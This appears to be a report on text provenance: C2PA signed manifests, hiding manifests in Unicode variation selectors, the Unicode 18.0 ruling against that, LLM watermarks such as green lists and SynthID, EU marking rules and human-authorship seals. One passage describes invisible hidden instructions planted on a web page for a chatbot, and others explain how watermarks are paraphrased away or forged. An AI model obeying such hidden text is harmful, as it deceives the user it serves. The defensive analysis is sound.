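C2PA calls the record a manifest. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on Arlow Bridge and its publishing software creates a manifest for the article.

1. The software writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the article's origin and edits. They might state that a person wrote the article on 3 March 2026 and that an editor shortened it the next day. If the article is based on an earlier file, an assertion can name that file as an "ingredient".
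2. The software computes a hash of the article and records it as another assertion, which ties the manifest to these exact words.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short document, the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. If anyone changes an assertion later, its hash no longer matches the signed list.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who controls the key, and usually a trusted timestamp.

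Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a program that checks the credential validates the signature and the timestamp, checks whether the authority has revoked the certificate, and then checks the assertions and any ingredients. Finally, it compares the article with the hash.

Anyone can make their own key and certificate and use them to produce a mathematically correct signature. C2PA therefore publishes a trust list of certificate authorities, and a checking program that uses the list will warn about a signer whose certificate comes from anywhere else. The certificates generally identify the program or device that made the manifest, such as a camera or an image generator. A newspaper or reporter wanting to be named can add a separately signed statement of identity.

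A valid credential does not show that the content is true. According to C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should cover only whether provenance information belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, not whether it is good or bad. If the newspaper's reporter repeats the AI news site's false story about a flood at Arlow Bridge, the credential on the article will still be valid.

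The assertions can be false too. If the reporter pastes in a chatbot's draft and the software records that a person wrote it, the signature protects the false statement from tampering as well as it would a true one. Statements that a person wrote the article or checked it against its sources are therefore attestations, as reliable as the signer. The evidence for the date is stronger because it comes from an outside authority. C2PA's implementation guidance describes a timestamp as "proof of existence" and lets a later program add one if the signing program was offline.

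Signed attestations still have some value to a developer. Nobody without the newspaper's key can sign an AI-written article in its name, and the newspaper can't later deny what it signed. A developer who finds false statements from one signer can stop accepting that signer's text.

### Writing a manifest in invisible characters

Version 2.3 of the specification introduced a way to embed a manifest in unstructured text, such as a .txt file or a chat message. Each byte of the manifest is a number from 0 to 255, and Unicode has exactly 256 variation selectors, which are characters that normally display nothing. C2PA matches each byte value with one selector and writes the manifest into the text as a long run of selectors.

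Variation selectors exist for a different purpose. Each one follows an ordinary character and requests a particular version of its appearance. For example, one selector after a heart requests the colourful emoji, and another requests the plain black symbol. UnicodeFYI's *Variation Selector* lists the two ranges of numbers that Unicode gives them, in hexadecimal (base 16). C2PA uses the selectors in order:

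| Byte value | Variation selector | Size of each selector in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | FE00 to FE0F | 3 bytes |
| 16 to 255 | E0100 to E01EF | 4 bytes |

The letter C, for instance, is byte 67. Subtracting 16 gives 51, which is 33 in hexadecimal, so the selector for C is E0133. A program written for the scheme can reverse the calculation for every selector and recover the manifest.

The price is size. UTF-8 is the usual way of storing text, and if all byte values are equally common, a selector takes up an average of

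(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 = 3.94 bytes.

A 10,000-byte manifest therefore adds about 39,000 bytes to the text. That is about 18% of the length of Wikipedia's article on the 2024 Olympics, but more than 400 times the length of the chatbot's 95-character sentence about Arlow Bridge.

C2PA had good reasons for accepting this. When someone copies a chatbot's answer into an email, only the characters are copied, so any record stored outside them is lost. The stated purpose of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a code library for the method, is to let provenance survive copying and pasting between systems that have no file. C2PA also wanted the text to remain usable as ordinary text. According to the specification, as quoted in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), C2PA chose variation selectors because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" and are valid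 Unicode characters.

Unicode's own advice seemed to support that choice. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences*, a program that doesn't support these selectors should behave as if they were absent, including when it searches or sorts. A search for "Arlow Bridge" should therefore work as before, even if these invisible characters follow the name.

However, the credential stays valid only if a reader copies the whole text unchanged. A single paragraph has no credential if the reader misses the run of selectors, and doesn't match the hash of the whole text if the reader includes them. A word processor that turns straight quotation marks into curly ones would also break the match. The method best suits short messages that people forward unchanged, but 39,000 extra bytes are also most disproportionate in a short message.

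### Methods for web pages and structured text

Most reference works reach readers as web pages, and C2PA has a less awkward method for those. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three ways of embedding a manifest in text under version 2.4. For a web page, the publisher puts either the manifest or a link to it in the HTML.

The method for structured text covers source code, configuration files and formats such as Markdown. It places the manifest in a comment, which software ignores, between two lines that mark its start and end. Anyone who opens the file can see this block. *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1* lists suitable comment styles for more than a dozen formats. In the code of *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.0*, the block holds either a web address for the manifest or the manifest itself in base64, which writes every three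 bytes as four ordinary characters.

A publisher can also leave the text unchanged and keep its manifests in a separate repository. C2PA's guidance suggests that the web server can point to the manifest in a header, a line of information that it sends with the page.

| Method | Effect of a 10,000-byte manifest on the text's size | When a reader copies the visible words |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Adds about 39,000 bytes | The manifest comes along if the reader copies everything |
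| HTML | Adds about 13,000 bytes, or a short link | The manifest stays behind |
| Comment in structured text | Adds about 13,000 bytes, or a short link | The manifest stays behind unless the reader copies the comment |
| Separate repository | None | The manifest stays behind |

According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves invisible characters for cases where no other method is feasible. A newspaper or an encyclopedia should therefore use the HTML method on its website. Text extraction for a training corpus normally discards the part of the page that holds the HTML credentials, though it might keep invisible characters. A developer who wanted the HTML credentials would have to read them before extracting the text.

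A repository might recover a lost manifest by storing a fingerprint of each signed text, which is a code that stays similar when the text changes slightly. It could then compare the fingerprint of a copy without a manifest with those it has stored. A match would be weaker evidence than a matching hash, because it shows only that the copy resembles a signed text. If the copy has 1876 where the signed article has 1874, the fingerprints may still match.

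### From the January paper to Unicode 18.0

Peter Constable of Microsoft and Joshua Hadley raised the matter with the Unicode Technical Committee in a background paper dated 13 January 2026. They argued that C2PA used valid characters in a way that didn't conform to the Unicode Standard. The standard describes a variation sequence as one ordinary character followed by one selector, and another part of the standard makes this description binding. A run of 10,000 selectors doesn't fit that description. Constable and Hadley acknowledged that their case was weaker because the section on variation selectors didn't explicitly mention conformance.

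The committee had recently considered a different proposal, for two invisible control characters that would declare whether text came from AI. Its experts objected that such information belongs in a layer above plain text, such as HTML. They also warned that invisible controls can interfere with searching and with the way letters join on screen, and that Unicode had already abandoned or discouraged several similar mechanisms, including invisible language tags. Constable and Hadley conceded that these objections would not have adequately answered C2PA, because its method was unlikely to affect searching or letter joining. They also suggested that the EU's new duty to mark AI output might explain C2PA's hurry.

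The committee discussed the paper at length later that month, covering fragility, security and conformance, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026). Participants also pointed out that text with embedded metadata is by nature structured data, and that the standard's own language on plain text and conformance had deficiencies. A C2PA representative at the meeting considered the scheme conformant. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and proposed Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, who leads C2PA's technical working group, for the role.

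In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed new definitions in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. A variation sequence would be exactly two characters long, and any selector outside such a pair would be "misplaced". For example, if two selectors follow the letter A, the second would be misplaced. In a C2PA manifest of 10,000 selectors, at least 9,999 would be misplaced.

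They also proposed that software display each misplaced selector as a missing glyph, typically an empty box. A one-line message with a credential would then end in thousands of boxes. They proposed this for security, because anyone can use the same mapping to hide a different message, such as an instruction to a chatbot that its user cannot see. A web page about Arlow Bridge could contain the invisible words "recommend the hotel next door", and a chatbot reading the page for a traveller might follow them.

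The committee adopted a revised version in April. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) record some disagreement over how far to go. Mark Davis, one of the proposal's authors, wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible. Markus Scherer, another author, said that earlier drafts with stronger language had failed to win agreement because of the many problematic cases. Constable agreed that hidden characters were an important security problem, but he considered that problem more complicated than the misunderstanding about metadata and separate from it.

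The draft of Unicode 18.0 contained new text on variation sequences in section 3.6.2. In the notes for reviewers, the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* said that the wording of earlier versions "was not completely clear" about variation sequences and conformance, so C2PA's reading of the old standard was at least understandable.

In July the committee decided to settle the question by adding notes to section 3.6.2. Under these notes, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026), it is not conformant to interpret misplaced selectors, or pairs that Unicode hasn't assigned, in any way the standard does not sanction. The decision applied to version 18.0, which the Consortium published on 16 September as *The Unicode® Standard* (2026). A program that reads a C2PA manifest out of variation selectors is therefore not following the standard.

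### How much the rule matters

Unicode can't forbid the scheme, because nobody has to follow its standard. C2PA could keep the method, and checking programs could still read the manifests. The rule matters because Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft all voted at the July meeting, and their products display, copy and filter much of the world's text. Three of the four are also C2PA members. If the four companies' software starts showing the selectors as boxes or removing them, the scheme will stop working for most people.

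Developers could plausibly strip these characters even without a rule. Constable told the July meeting that they might do so for security, since attackers can use such characters against language models, and noted that C2PA's specifications accept that provenance metadata can be removed. A company that trains or runs a chatbot has a good reason to delete any long run of invisible characters before the text reaches the model. A filter could keep the runs that decode to a valid manifest, but an attacker could put a hidden instruction inside an assertion and sign it.

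Unicode has the stronger argument on security and on the purpose of plain text. But C2PA's practical problem remains, because a copied message has nowhere else to carry a signed record. Constable reported that the EU's code of practice on marking AI output says metadata cannot be embedded in plain text, so complying with the law is no longer a reason to use the method. Roozbeh Pournader, another participant, said that some users of C2PA's specifications wanted to mark plain text even where the law didn't require it.

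### Who would sign an encyclopedia article

An encyclopedia's web pages can use the HTML method, so Unicode's objection doesn't affect them. Signing them is a harder problem, because a newspaper article has one publisher that can take responsibility for all of it, while a Wikipedia article may have hundreds of authors, most of them pseudonymous, and none responsible for the whole text.

| Signer | What the signature could show | Main difficulty |
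|---|---|---|
| Each editor | The holder of a certain key made this edit | Few volunteers would obtain a key and a certificate |
| Wikipedia's server | A certain account saved this revision at a certain time | The edit history already shows this |
| A reviewer | A named person compared this revision with its sources | Somebody has to do the checking |

If every editor signed, C2PA's format could in principle represent the article's whole history, with each revision listing the previous one as an ingredient. For an article with 56 revisions, the average on French Wikipedia, manifests of 10,000 bytes each would total 560,000 bytes, or about 2.2 million bytes when encoded as invisible characters. Any editor without a signing key would leave a gap in the chain.

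A certificate that gives a real name would expose Wikipedia editors who write about dangerous subjects under a pseudonym. One that gives only the account name would add little, because the account's password already prevents strangers from saving edits under that name.

### What happens at the next edit

Suppose the server signs the Arlow Bridge article after the editor has corrected 1876 to 1874. An hour later, someone adds a comma. The new revision has a different hash, so the old credential no longer matches the current page, although it remains valid for the old revision. The server has to sign again, perhaps every few minutes on a busy page.

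The website also has to decide which text to sign. Wikipedia stores each article as wikitext, a source text with simple formatting codes, and turns it into HTML for readers. Many articles include templates, which are shared pieces of text or layout. When someone edits a template, the displayed version of every article that uses it can change without a new revision of the article. A signature on the displayed page would then fail, so signing the wikitext would be more stable. But a reader's browser doesn't normally receive the wikitext and would have to fetch it to check the signature.

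Expiry can be useful for a reviewer's signature. If a reviewer checks three statements against the county history and signs the revision, the signature shouldn't cover the sentence about the flood that another editor adds later. But the added comma also cancels the signature, and a reviewer who has spent an hour in a library won't want to go back because of a change in punctuation.

A developer could solve much of this by using WikiWho's word-by-word histories to treat only the words added after the signed revision as unchecked. The developer would need some care, because a small insertion can reverse the meaning of old words. If someone changes "It closed in 1931" to "It never closed in 1931", four of the five words still come from the checked revision.

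### Whether the server should sign every revision

Automatic signing would be easy to add to Wikipedia's software, since the server already records the time, the account and a hash for each revision. It would help most with copies outside Wikipedia. A developer who receives an article from another company could check the signature offline to confirm that the text is exactly what the server saved. Without a signature, the developer can still compare the copy with the public history, as long as Wikipedia is online and nobody has deleted the page.

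The signature would be less useful against dishonesty or a break-in at Wikipedia. Whoever controlled the server could alter an old revision and sign it again with the same key, much as the operator of Archive.today was able to change saved pages without changing their dates. Timestamps from an outside authority would prevent this, because the authority would put the current date on the altered version.

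Wikipedia could get that protection with less storage by using one timestamped hash for all of a day's revisions, or 365 timestamps a year, regardless of the number of edits. Giving each of French Wikipedia's 153.6 million revisions its own 10,000-byte manifest would take up about 1.5 terabytes.

In either case the server would sign every edit within a second of its arrival, whether it was vandalism, a chatbot's report of an invented flood or a careful correction. A "valid credential" badge on the page could then mislead readers, many of whom would probably assume that somebody had approved the text. Signing every revision would give developers slightly stronger evidence of the text's date and origin, but no further evidence that a human wrote or checked it.

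### Signing a standard

A standards document is better suited to a signature because it has one publisher and a fixed text for each version. At the committee's April meeting, the Unicode Consortium's editors discussed removing the password protection from the PDF of the Unicode Standard. Ken Whistler explained that the protection dated from the early days of Unicode, when the standard was contentious and people might have passed off altered copies as the real one. Jan Kučera asked whether the editors were considering signing the PDFs, and Liang Hai replied that they thought signing was valuable but didn't want to make it a condition for removing the password.

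A password of this kind only makes a PDF harder to edit, while a signature would let anyone detect a change. PDF also has a built-in place for signatures, so the Consortium would not need invisible characters. However, the HTML version of the standard is authoritative, and the Consortium produces the PDF from it for archives. A developer could use a signed PDF to confirm the wording of version 18.0, including the rule on variation selectors, but would have to check any text taken from the web pages against the PDF.

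## Watermarks in AI output and the EU's marking rule

Signatures and edit histories mark text that people publish or check. AI companies can instead mark the text their models write, so that developers can remove it and keep the rest. EU law has required such marks on the output of new AI systems since August 2026 and on that of older systems since 2 December.

The usual mark for plain text is a watermark in the model's word choices. Unlike C2PA's invisible manifests, it adds no characters, so it survives copying and pasting and doesn't depend on how software treats Unicode.

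### How a green-list watermark works

A language model gives every token it could write next a score and then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to come up. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple way to leave a pattern in these draws:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number.
2. It uses this number to start a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
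3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token using the adjusted scores, and the software starts again with a new pair of lists.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. Other readers see nothing unusual, because a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a".

The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2. Suppose a chatbot writing about Arlow Bridge is equally likely to use "replaced" or "succeeded". If only "succeeded" is green, the bonus raises its probability from 50% to 88%.

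The bonus has little effect where only one word is right. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If a model gives that word a 99.9% probability and it is red, the green alternatives have a combined probability of less than 1% even with the bonus. Encyclopedia articles are full of names, dates and titles, so they probably carry a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length.

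### Testing a long passage and a short edit

To test a text, the holder of the key calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The expected number of green tokens without a watermark is γT, and z shows how many standard deviations the actual number is above it.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 128 of a passage's 200 tokens are green. The table compares this passage with a 30-token edit that has almost the same share of green tokens.

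| | 200-token passage | 30-token edit |
|---|---|---|
| Green tokens expected without a watermark | 100 | 15 |
| Green tokens found | 128 (64%) | 19 (63%) |
| Standard deviation | 7.07 | 2.74 |
| z | 3.96 | 1.46 |
| Chance of at least this many without a watermark | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| Green tokens needed for z above 4 | 129 | 26 |

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses a threshold of z > 4, which wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. The long passage falls one green token short. The short edit would need 26 green tokens out of 30 to pass, which is unlikely unless the watermark is very strong. If volunteers lowered the threshold enough to catch the edit, they would also flag about one in ten human edits of the same length.

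Many Wikipedia edits are shorter than 30 tokens. The chatbot's sentence about Arlow Bridge has 18 words. Volunteers could get a clearer result by combining several edits from one account. Seven edits of 30 tokens, each with 19 green tokens, give a z of about 3.9. That would be good evidence that the account's owner uses a watermarked chatbot, but it wouldn't show which edits came from the chatbot.

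### What editing does to the pattern

Changing the words in a text quickly weakens its watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. Changing a quarter of the words lowers the detection rate to 17%.

This steep drop makes sense if the watermark works roughly like a green list, because changing a word also spoils the test for the words that follow it. If each list depends only on the previous token, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens leaves 0.75², or 56%, of the pairs intact, and z falls from 3.96 to about 2.2. If each list depends on the previous four tokens, 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the five-token sequences stay intact, and z falls to about 0.9.

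Paraphrasing the whole text, or translating it with a program that adds no watermark, removes nearly all of the pattern. A developer may therefore miss AI text that its publisher rewrote to avoid detection, but catch text that someone pasted unchanged. Catching unchanged text still has some value, because a human is least likely to have checked it carefully.

### Google's SynthID-Text

The bonus in a green-list watermark makes some words more likely. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls such watermarks "biased", unlike unbiased watermarks, which leave each word's overall probability unchanged and alter only the source of randomness. According to Anthropic, unbiased methods go back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and include Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

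SynthID-Text chooses each word in a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidates with their normal probabilities, such as "replaced", "succeeded", "replaced" again and "supplanted". For each round, the software uses the key and the preceding words to give every candidate a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and the software settles ties at random. The winners have more 1s than chance would produce, and the holder of the key can count them. The tournament can't affect the choice if all the candidates are the same word, as they probably would be after "Isaac Newton's Principia".

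Google DeepMind published the method in the journal Nature in 2024, along with the results of a live test. The company gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for ordinary answers. Across nearly 20 million answers, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Ratings are a rough measure because most users never give one, but both tests suggest that readers don't notice the watermark. The tests don't show how much of it remains after people edit the answers and publish them elsewhere. Before publishing the paper, Google DeepMind (2024) said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI text.

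### Which companies watermark text

Before the EU's rule, a company that watermarked its text risked losing customers to one that didn't. Willison (2024) cites a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. He concluded that watermarking was a competitive disadvantage and ineffective, since anyone determined to cheat could use another model. The rule reduces the competitive disadvantage because it applies to every provider in the EU market.

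Anthropic watermarks text with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all current Claude models and several older ones as watermarked, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region.

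OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it covers eligible output from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in the EU, and that customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere. A draft that an editor generates in ChatGPT may therefore carry a watermark in Berlin but not in Boston.

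Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have also signed the provider section of the EU's code of practice. Signing commits a company to that section, but does not show that all of its models already watermark their text. The European Commission listed 103 signatories of the provider section on 18 November 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models are widely used, was not among them.

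The rule doesn't apply retroactively to content from before 2 August 2026, as Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* notes. Even if all AI output were marked from now on, the web would still contain more than three and a half years of mostly unmarked chatbot output.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of what a developer could gain. Suppose again that 24% of pages contain AI text and that half of those carry a watermark. A detector that catches 80% of the marked pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human pages would reduce the AI share from 24% to about 16%. If people had changed a quarter of the words on every marked page, the share would fall only to about 23%. The detector should work better on pages much longer than 200 tokens.

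### What a watermark would find on Wikipedia

Anthropic warns that a detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. For several uses of Claude, the table compares the likely result with English Wikipedia's March 2026 rule.

| What the editor does | Likely watermark | English Wikipedia's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has Claude write a long article | Detectable | Forbidden |
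| Has Claude write it, then corrects it against the county history | Usually still detectable | Forbidden |
| Has Claude fix the grammar in the editor's own article | Little or none | Allowed |
| Has Claude translate an article from German, then checks it | Detectable | Allowed |

The watermark matches the rule quite well for authorship, apart from translations. It is a poor indicator of whether someone has checked the text, because an editor who corrects one wrong year barely changes the pattern.

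### Open-weight models and forged marks

People who run an open-weight model with their own software can leave out the step that adds a watermark. To prevent this, a developer could train the model to produce the watermark without that step.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested this idea by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" that used a watermark. The student learned to write text with an easily detectable pattern without the watermarking software. However, it lost the pattern after further training on ordinary text, a routine way to adapt an open model. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, recommends building marks into open-weight models but recognises that users can change those models later.

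The same result creates a risk of forgery. Someone could train a model to imitate Claude's watermark, then use it to write false statements and make Anthropic look responsible. Changing a few words in genuine watermarked text is simpler. If someone adds "after a flood" to Claude's paragraph about Arlow Bridge, the watermark will probably survive, and the detector can't show that Claude never mentioned a flood.

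Puccetti describes a general trade-off between marks that survive editing, which also stay on text after malicious edits, and digital signatures, which are hard to forge but easy to remove. Using both would help, but an attacker could remove the signature and then alter the watermarked words. For a developer, a forged watermark is less dangerous than a missing one, because it only leads them to discard a good page of human writing, while a missing one can let unchecked AI text into the corpus.

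### Traces in models trained on watermarked text

If watermarked text gets through the filter, it can leave a trace in the new model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) studies a case with two developers, Alice and Bob. Alice's chatbot watermarks its answers. Bob fine-tunes his own model, which means he trains it further on a smaller dataset that includes instructions and answers from Alice's chatbot. Alice tests whether Bob's model prefers the tokens that are green under her key. A model that had never learned from her text should choose them no more often than expected by chance.

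*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on this study, reports that Alice could detect the trace when as little as 5% of Bob's fine-tuning text carried her watermark. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵, so a model trained without any of her text would produce a result this strong less than once in 100,000 tests. The trace's strength depended on the share of watermarked text, how robust the watermark was and how Bob trained the model.

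The test works because Alice can examine far more text from a model than a volunteer has in one edit. If half of the vocabulary is green and Bob's model chooses a green token 50.5% of the time, 200 tokens give a z of 0.14, which is indistinguishable from chance, while a million tokens give a z of 10. Alice must count each repeated sequence only once, because a phrase that Bob's model often uses could otherwise distort the result.

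A developer could use the same test to find out whether a filter had missed much watermarked text. The test would not identify the watermarked pages or show whether their statements were false. The fine-tuning result also doesn't establish how well the test works for a main training run of trillions of tokens, where several companies' watermarks may each make up a small share of the text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* found that models need many more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text only slightly, so traces of Claude's watermark may be harder to detect than those of a strong green list.

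Publishers can also mark their own text to find out who trains on it. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) added passages about an invented entity to training text, then checked whether the model had memorised the entity's attributes (*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*). The passages read like normal text, so they are hard for a developer to filter out. Mapmakers have long added invented streets to catch copiers in a similar way. But an encyclopedia that did this would have to publish false statements on purpose, and its readers would see them too.

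### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". According to Conventus Law, a legal publication, the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 say that providers must both mark the output and make it detectable, so a mark that nobody can detect is not enough.

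The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that entered the market on or after that date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, gave older systems until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported from Poland that the duty took effect for older systems on 2 December.

Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with editing. Puccetti notes that the law doesn't define such assistance, but suggests it could include standard editing and grammar corrections to a person's own text. This would be close to the copyediting English Wikipedia allows.

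According to the European Commission, Article 50(4) separately requires organisations to visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone has editorial responsibility for it. The exemption doesn't require a human author, so a newspaper that takes editorial responsibility could publish a chatbot's reviewed draft without a label. In its description, the Commission doesn't say that the reviewer must compare the text with its sources, so a person hasn't necessarily verified an unlabelled article.

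The labelling duty also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A volunteer who pastes a chatbot's draft into Wikipedia is therefore probably exempt, although the chatbot's provider still has to mark the output.

### What the code of practice requires for text

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes itself as a voluntary way to comply with these duties. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

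Under the measures summarised by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, providers attach digitally signed metadata where possible and put an imperceptible watermark in the content. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output. Text in a chat window has no room for signed metadata, so the watermark is the main mark.

PPC Land reports that the watermarking measure sets a threshold of 200 tokens for text. That is about 150 words. A chatbot's answer below that length may have no watermark, and many additions to Wikipedia are shorter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites comments by Kalina Bontcheva, one of the chairs who led the drafting, who explained that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

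### Who can use the detectors

The code requires providers to offer a free way to detect their marks. However, according to the law firm PLMJ, only specialists get access to less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text. Open access would let people edit a text and test it repeatedly until the watermark disappeared, and could lead to more false accusations.

Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some business customers. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Wiki Education could apply to Anthropic as an educational organisation and Wikimédia France as a civil society group, but individual Wikipedia volunteers don't obviously fit any category.

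Anthropic's list doesn't mention builders of training corpora either. A nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI might qualify as a research organisation, but a commercial developer would be asking a competitor for help. Each AI company can use its key to remove its own models' output from a crawl but can't recognise a rival's watermark.

Even with access, a corpus builder checking 1,000 documents a second would need 112 days to run one company's detector on the Olmo team's 9.7 billion documents. Using several detectors would also flag more human pages by mistake. If five companies' detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human pages, independently of one another, together they flag about 4.9%. Stricter thresholds would wrongly flag fewer human pages but miss more AI text.

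Puccetti proposes a central service that would check a text for signed metadata and, if it finds none, send the text to each participating company's detector. Under the code, providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, either by routing queries through a common standard or by adding a public signpost to their output that shows which detector to use. If software could read the signpost without a key, a corpus builder could drop the text without using any company's detector. But people who want to hide AI use would also know exactly what to remove.

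## Seals and declarations of human authorship

Writers who hide their use of AI have a reason to remove a watermark. Several organisations now offer a seal to writers who want to show that they used no AI. Some seals rely on the writer's promise and others on a detector, while some software companies record the writing process.

### The Authors Guild's certification

The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched its Human Authored seal for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors can register books published in the United States and unpublished manuscripts, but not articles. Members pay nothing, while other authors pay $10 per title and have to prove their identity to an outside company. Each title gets a number in a public database.

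The author signs a licence agreement declaring that people wrote all but a trivial amount of the text. Software may correct spelling and grammar word by word, but a book in which AI rewrote full sentences doesn't qualify. The rule on using AI for planning has become stricter. In its March announcement, the Authors Guild allowed AI for research, brainstorming and outlining. In its FAQ, the Guild now accepts AI outlining only "at a very high level", and regards characters or plots developed with AI as contrary to the spirit of the scheme, even if a person then writes every word.

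The Guild doesn't examine the book. An author who makes a false declaration breaks the contract, infringes the Guild's trademark, and may be committing consumer fraud. The author could have to pay substantial damages.

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, argued in March 2026 that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't candid about their AI use. After talking to small presses that run Pangram on their authors' manuscripts, she guessed that 25% to 50% of nonfiction books contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. She sees no evidence yet that the seal matters to readers.

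Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that no detector is accurate enough for the Guild's purposes. She said that most authors are honest, that few would risk "liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars", and that much of the economy depends on promises that courts can enforce. The Guild would prefer labels on AI-generated books, but Congress hasn't required them. Amazon asks its authors about AI use but doesn't publish the answers.

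Rasenberger is right that a promise with penalties is worth more than a bare statement, but how much more depends on the risk of getting caught. If a false declaration could cost an author $200,000 but the Guild would discover only one in 1,000, the expected cost is $200. The Guild also has little money for lawsuits, which Rasenberger says cost at least six figures each. If each paid registration leaves $8 after an identity check costing about $2, the Guild would need 12,500 paid registrations to fund one $100,000 lawsuit.

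On the other hand, Friedman's point about readers weakens her point about honesty, because few authors have a reason to lie to get the seal if it doesn't sell books. More authors would have a reason to lie if AI developers began paying more for certified books, so the seal is probably more reliable now than it would be if developers depended on it.

Honest authors can also unknowingly sign a false declaration. One of Friedman's readers described a manuscript that takes years to write and asked how its author could know whether an early editor had used AI. The Guild requires every co-author to sign, which is manageable for a book by two people. It plans to extend the scheme to articles, but a Wikipedia article could need hundreds of signatures and identity checks.

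### Seals based on a detector

Verify My Writing, a company founded by the journalist Derek Newton, runs text through a detector, often Pangram, instead of asking for a promise of human authorship. It gives the text a "human score" from 0 to 100, and a score of 95 or more earns a seal. The Romance Studio's *How Verify My Writing Helps Publishers Spot AI-Generated Content Fast* lists prices starting at $10 for a scan of up to 2,500 words, with a typical novel at $65.

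Newton explained the score in an interview with the novelist Andrea Bartz (2026), in *We needed a way to take AI use away from accusation*. A score of 80 means about four-fifths of the text looks human, not that the whole text has an 80% chance of being human. A 100,000-word book could therefore earn the seal with 5,000 words that look AI-written. That is a chapter's worth of text, far more than the trifling amount the Guild allows.

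No Film School's *Verify My Writing/ISA Create a Way to Certify Human Screenwriters* quotes the company as claiming one error in 10,000 paragraphs and equating that to "99.9999%". One error in 10,000 is an accuracy of 99.99%. More seriously, the claim doesn't separate human text that the detector flags, which denies an honest writer the seal, from AI text that it misses, which then receives the seal.

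In May 2026 the book critic Ron Charles reported in *Will Human-Raised Children Become a Luxury Product?* that Verify My Writing had certified an AI-written article as "100% Human Based". He had given ChatGPT the transcript of an interview with Newton and asked for a 500-word article in his own style. The process took 90 seconds and cost $10. Bartz, who had called the service "the real deal", then added a note to her interview saying that nobody can be sure that text is AI-written without a leftover prompt or an admission. One test can't show how often the service misses AI text, but Charles needed no special skill to get the certificate.

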